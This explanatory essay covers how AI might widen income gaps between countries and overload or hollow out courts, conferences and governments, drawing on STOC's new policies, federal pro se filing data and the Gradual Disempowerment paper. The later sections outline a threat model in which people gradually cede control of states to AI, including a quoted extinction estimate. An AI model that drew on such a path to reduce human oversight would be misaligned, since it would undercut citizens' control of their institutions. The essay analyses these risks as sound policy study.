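Average income in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) estimates how far poorer countries would fall behind if AI sped up growth elsewhere first. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is also one of the donors that RAND lists in Sytsma's report. Rafael Latham-Proença, who wrote the essay, makes grants to speed up growth in poorer countries, so the essay's conclusion supports his own programme.

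*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models machines taking over a rising share of tasks along an S-curve. In the model, the leading economies, including China, automate fully in 15 years and then grow 18% a year. Poorer countries follow the same curve ten years later. Both the acceleration and the fixed lag result from a steady fall in the cost of machines.

Poorer countries would lag partly because their wages are lower. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. If the robot's cost halves every three years, it takes about 14 years to fall to $2,000. Poorer countries also face higher interest rates and less reliable electricity, and more of their output comes from physical work such as farming and mining.

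After 25 years, average income among the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China would be about a fifth of what it would have been with no lag, though still higher than today. This result follows largely from two of the assumptions, since an economy that grows at 18% instead of 2% for ten years ends up more than four times as large as it would otherwise have been. If full automation produced growth of only 5%, the same lag would reduce incomes by about a quarter.

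The grantmaker Coefficient Giving values shortening the lag by one year at $42.6 trillion of income, more than a third of the world's annual output. It equates this with saving 115 million lives, using its own formula for valuing income.

The lag could be longer or shorter. Some countries might never fully adopt the technology, just as electricity still hasn't reached everyone. But AI could also supply skills that poorer countries lack, such as the chemical engineering needed to run a plant in Nigeria. If robot costs halved every year, the wait in Lilongwe would be under five years. The leading economies would probably also be growing faster, though, so Malawi might fall just as many doublings behind. Latham-Proença expects the gap to close afterwards only if growth then comes mainly from ideas that anyone can copy, and less from expensive machines.

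The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. It doesn't model such a divergence and mostly leaves AGI out of its analysis. It compares countries' investment, AI models and AI use, and generally ranks the United States first. The Council ends its paper by promoting the Trump administration's policies, and its choice of figures sometimes favours the United States. For example, it contrasts $109 billion of private American AI investment in 2024 with $9 billion in China, though it also cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending for 2025.

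By its figures, middle-income economies accounted for half of the world's AI use in 2024 and low-income economies for less than 1%, partly because many people there lack electricity. The council suggests that AI might reach such countries through smartphones, much as many of them skipped landlines and adopted mobile phones. That would help clinics and small traders sooner than farms that need harvesting machines.

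## How could AI overtake governments and other public institutions?

A firm that falls behind loses customers to rivals, but people who dislike their country's tax office or supreme court can't switch to another one. Models of competition between firms therefore explain little about public institutions. Courts and agencies also change more slowly than firms, because a law or an agreement among many people usually fixes what they do. They rarely close. A court can keep its building, staff and legal powers while people wait years for a judgment, settle their disputes without it, or receive judgments that software has in effect written.

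An institution can lose its role without disappearing. AI could cause this by creating more work than the institution can process, or by taking over decisions that officials used to make. AI could also do so much of a country's work that the government no longer needs its citizens' labour and taxes, and has less reason to listen to them.

### More work than an institution can process

Delays grow much faster than workload once an institution is nearly full. In the simplest model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and one office handles them in turn:

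average time to a decision = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

An office that can decide 100 cases a month and receives 80 takes an average of a day and a half to decide a case after receiving it. With 95 cases it takes six days, and with 99 it takes a month. Above 100, the backlog grows for as long as the excess lasts. Real court cases take far longer because they have many steps, but their delays also rise sharply as courts near full capacity.

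The overtaking rule gives the time until an office's workload reaches its capacity. Suppose an office uses 80% of its capacity, which grows 3% a year. It has about three and a half years to prepare if its workload grows 10% a year, but four months if its workload doubles every year.

The workload at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, doubled in a year. Like a court, STOC has to judge what people send it, and researchers' careers depend on its decisions, although it is not part of any government. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. The organisers feared that a flood of papers would make proper discussion impossible, and that some authors would be unable to answer basic questions about their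 own results.

The public list of submissions to STOC for 2027 contains 1,665 papers, roughly double the number in each of the previous two years and slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers expected. The organisers write that the 2025 and 2026 conferences "had ~800 submissions", which almost certainly means about 800 each. On that reading, they forecast an increase of 50 to 100%, which fits the growth of 50% and 66% at two related conferences. Nobody has published a count of how many of the papers AI wrote, and some of the growth may come from established researchers who now work faster.

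The programme committee has 99 members. If each paper needs three readers and the members do all the reading, each must read about 50 papers, up from 24 when there were 800 submissions. In response, the committee changed its rules so that each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name, and every submission is public. STOC's call for papers also requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it.

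Only the limit of five papers directly restricts volume, and it would not stop a thousand newcomers from submitting one paper each. The video makes authors put some effort into each submission again. Watching all 1,665 videos would take about 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member, but members need to watch only when they doubt that the authors understand their paper. The committee could make these changes within one yearly cycle because they required only its own vote and the approval of a steering committee.

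American federal courts have much less freedom to adapt. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which someone appeared without a lawyer rose from a long-run average of 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. By the second quarter of 2025, such cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before capable AI. Each motion, response, order or hearing entered on the docket takes up some of the court's time. The cases were not ending any faster, and only Congress can add federal judges. Shah and Levy contrast the courts, which can't stop accepting cases, with the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which temporarily closed to submissions in 2023 when it received five times the usual number.

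*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that civil filings by people without lawyers rose 54.7% after ChatGPT's release, from about 4,200 to 6,400 a quarter, but all civil filings rose only 2.9%. Even if a case without a lawyer took a judge twice as long as one with a lawyer, the total workload would have risen by only about 8%. That could still cause long delays in courts that were already near capacity. These figures are averages over almost three years, and the share of cases without a lawyer had reached 22.3% by the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year.

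It is not certain that AI caused the increase, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that it did. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that filings had been rising since 2021, that household debt was growing, and that federal agencies cut back their enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which left more people to sue without lawyers. But Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers was almost flat before ChatGPT and then rose by three percentage points a year. The enforcement cuts came more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so they do not easily explain a change that began soon after it, though they may well have added to the large jump in 2025.

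No one knows how many court documents are written with AI. Shah and Levy's detector flagged 1% of sampled complaints in 2023 and 18% in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California. The same researchers showed that a detector could flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of one set of complaints, depending on its settings. They calibrated their own estimate on filings that cited invented cases, where AI had almost certainly been used.

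Judges have begun to limit access to the courts. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that a Florida appeal court barred a former lawyer from submitting his own filings in his case after he allegedly swamped a trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated. *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports that an appeal judge in British Columbia gave the warning quoted in its title. Orders like the one in Florida restrict one persistent filer at a time, so they would do less about the complaints that Cohen-Sasson's method flagged as AI-written, which came disproportionately from people appearing in the data for the first time.

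Courts dismissed 61% of the complaints that the method flagged, compared with 54% of similar complaints that it did not flag. A larger share of the flagged complaints may therefore have been weak, but nearly two in five were not dismissed, and some of the people who filed them might otherwise never have reached a court. A stricter filter would save judges' time, but partly by turning such people away.

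### Decisions that officials hand to AI

Overloaded government offices have an obvious reason to let AI make some of their decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how many small steps like this could erode people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, without any AI system seizing power. Each step can be sensible by itself. AI can work through files all night, apply a policy consistently and cost less than a civil servant. Governments may also find AI easier to control, since it does not take bribes or build a following of its own.

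Politicians might keep the formal power to make laws but ask AI which ones to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. The law could then become too complicated for anyone to understand without AI. An oversight board might remain but need another AI system to understand what it was overseeing. Although a court or ministry has no direct rival, states compete in defence and trade. Kulveit and colleagues expect this competition to push governments to delegate to AI faster than they otherwise would.

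Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet point out in *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) that government agencies increasingly use AI to write, interpret and carry out policy, while the rules on delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing decisions in court still assume a human official. Their argument is about legal concepts and does not establish how much agencies delegate to AI.

A human signature is weak evidence that a human made the decision. An official who approves 200 AI-drafted benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Officially she made all 200, but she can't have read many of them closely. But an institution can delegate decisions without losing control. A tax office that lets software assess ordinary returns still controls the outcome if its staff can explain the result, change the method and do the work themselves when the software fails.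 Its control becomes doubtful when the staff who could do this have left and nobody has trained replacements.

### A state that needs its citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues think people influence governments explicitly, through elections, protests and courts, and also because governments need them to work, pay taxes, fight and staff offices. A government that wants skilled workers has to run schools, and one that wants a willing army has to give its soldiers a reason to be loyal. They argue that this dependence has done at least as much as voting to make states serve their populations. They say it helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, because both had invested in educating their people.

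Some writers compare a state funded by AI with a "rentier state", one that lives on income such as oil revenue. A government funded by oil can tax its citizens very little, so they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. It can also buy the loyalty of the army and the wealthy.

Suppose a government collects £100 billion a year in tax, £80 billion from people's wages and spending and £20 billion from companies. If protesters stopped half of the tax on wages and spending, the government would lose £40 billion. If AI companies instead paid £90 billion and people paid £10 billion, the same protest would cost the government £5 billion.

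Sharing out the wealth from AI would not restore this leverage. If most people lived on state payments, they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because using the state to correct the economy makes everyone rely more on the state continuing to behave well.

The comparison with oil has weaknesses. Political scientists disagree about how much oil income itself damages democracy, and Norway was a democracy long before it found large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one. Institutions that predate the money may survive it, although Norway's government still taxes its people heavily and needs their work. AI profits also differ from oil in the ground because the companies that earn them can lobby or move abroad. A government that stopped depending on its citizens might come to depend on a few companies instead.

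In another respect, the comparison with oil may understate the danger. Oil revenue can pay for soldiers and police but can't replace them, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI could run surveillance and weapons, so a government might need far fewer people who could refuse.

### Can institutions keep control?

Governments have powers that no company can acquire by growing. They can tax AI profits, require a person to approve certain decisions, forbid AI systems to own property and refuse permission for a data centre. Kulveit and colleagues recommend several such measures but expect them to work mostly as stopgaps, because evasion and foreign competition would weaken them, as they would limits on automation. Revenue from a tax on AI profits could also let a government neglect its citizens, as oil revenue can, unless citizens keep some control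 over the money.

Institutions can also use AI themselves. If it halved the time a judge needed for each case, the same court could handle twice as many. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, proposes a secure system, controlled by the judiciary, in which courts could test the most advanced models. The gain might not last, because the people who file cases would have better AI too. They can use a new model the day it comes out, whereas a court has to test it first. Courts would also be relieving overload by delegating more work to AI, so the value of doing this depends on whether judges really check the results. For citizens, Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would argue for people's interests quickly enough to keep up with automated government.

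Another reply is that people will resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse, so that society in their scenario slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise, fight over AI and change course, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive, because fear of what is coming can motivate people as much as its arrival. Industrialisation, for instance, brought dangerous factories and crowded slums, but also trade unions, safety laws and votes for working men.

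This is a fair criticism of any forecast that extends a trend in a straight line. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because factory owners needed their workers and a strike could stop production. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that even the worst governments of the past relied on people and could collapse if they failed to meet basic needs. Earlier upheavals are therefore good evidence that people will object, but weaker evidence that their objections will succeed once machines can do the work. Timing matters because voters would have far more power if they demanded limits while employers and armies still needed them.

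### What could be measured

Overload is the easiest of these processes to quantify, because queueing models already exist and courts publish their caseloads. For the other processes, *Gradual Disempowerment* describes mechanisms but gives no timetable. It includes a simplified curve in which wages rise and then collapse shortly before full automation, but it describes the state's path only in words. It also quotes a guess by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, not based on a model, that there is a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, most probably between 2030 and 2040.

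Kulveit and colleagues suggest several political indicators, such as the complexity of new laws and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, but do not report values for them. The table lists some measures that governments or researchers could collect.

| Process | Possible measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Pending cases divided by cases decided per month | Courts can shorten the queue by dismissing more cases |
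| Delegation | Share of AI-drafted decisions that officials change | A low share could mean good drafts or careless officials |
| Rules falling behind | Time needed to change a rule divided by the doubling time of AI use | Different measures of AI use double at very different speeds |
| Less dependence on citizens | Share of public revenue that comes from people's wages and spending | People may keep their votes and rights even if they pay little tax |

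Overload can be measured by waiting time. A court with 2,400 pending cases that decides 200 a month has a year's work waiting, and if that wait grows while dismissals stay level, the court is falling behind. To measure how much officials delegate to AI, a government could mix deliberately wrong drafts in with the AI drafts they review and count how many they catch. If officials changed only 1% of ordinary drafts but caught 95% of the wrong ones, they would still be exercising judgement. If they caught only 10%, the AI would be making most of the decisions.

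The STOC conference changed its rules in about the time its submissions took to double. A legislature that needed three years to pass a law would fall much further behind something that doubled every six months, as AI companies' revenue recently has. What it was trying to regulate would be 64 times larger by the time the law passed. The share of American firms that use AI has been doubling more slowly, about every 21 months, and at that rate it would less than quadruple in three years.
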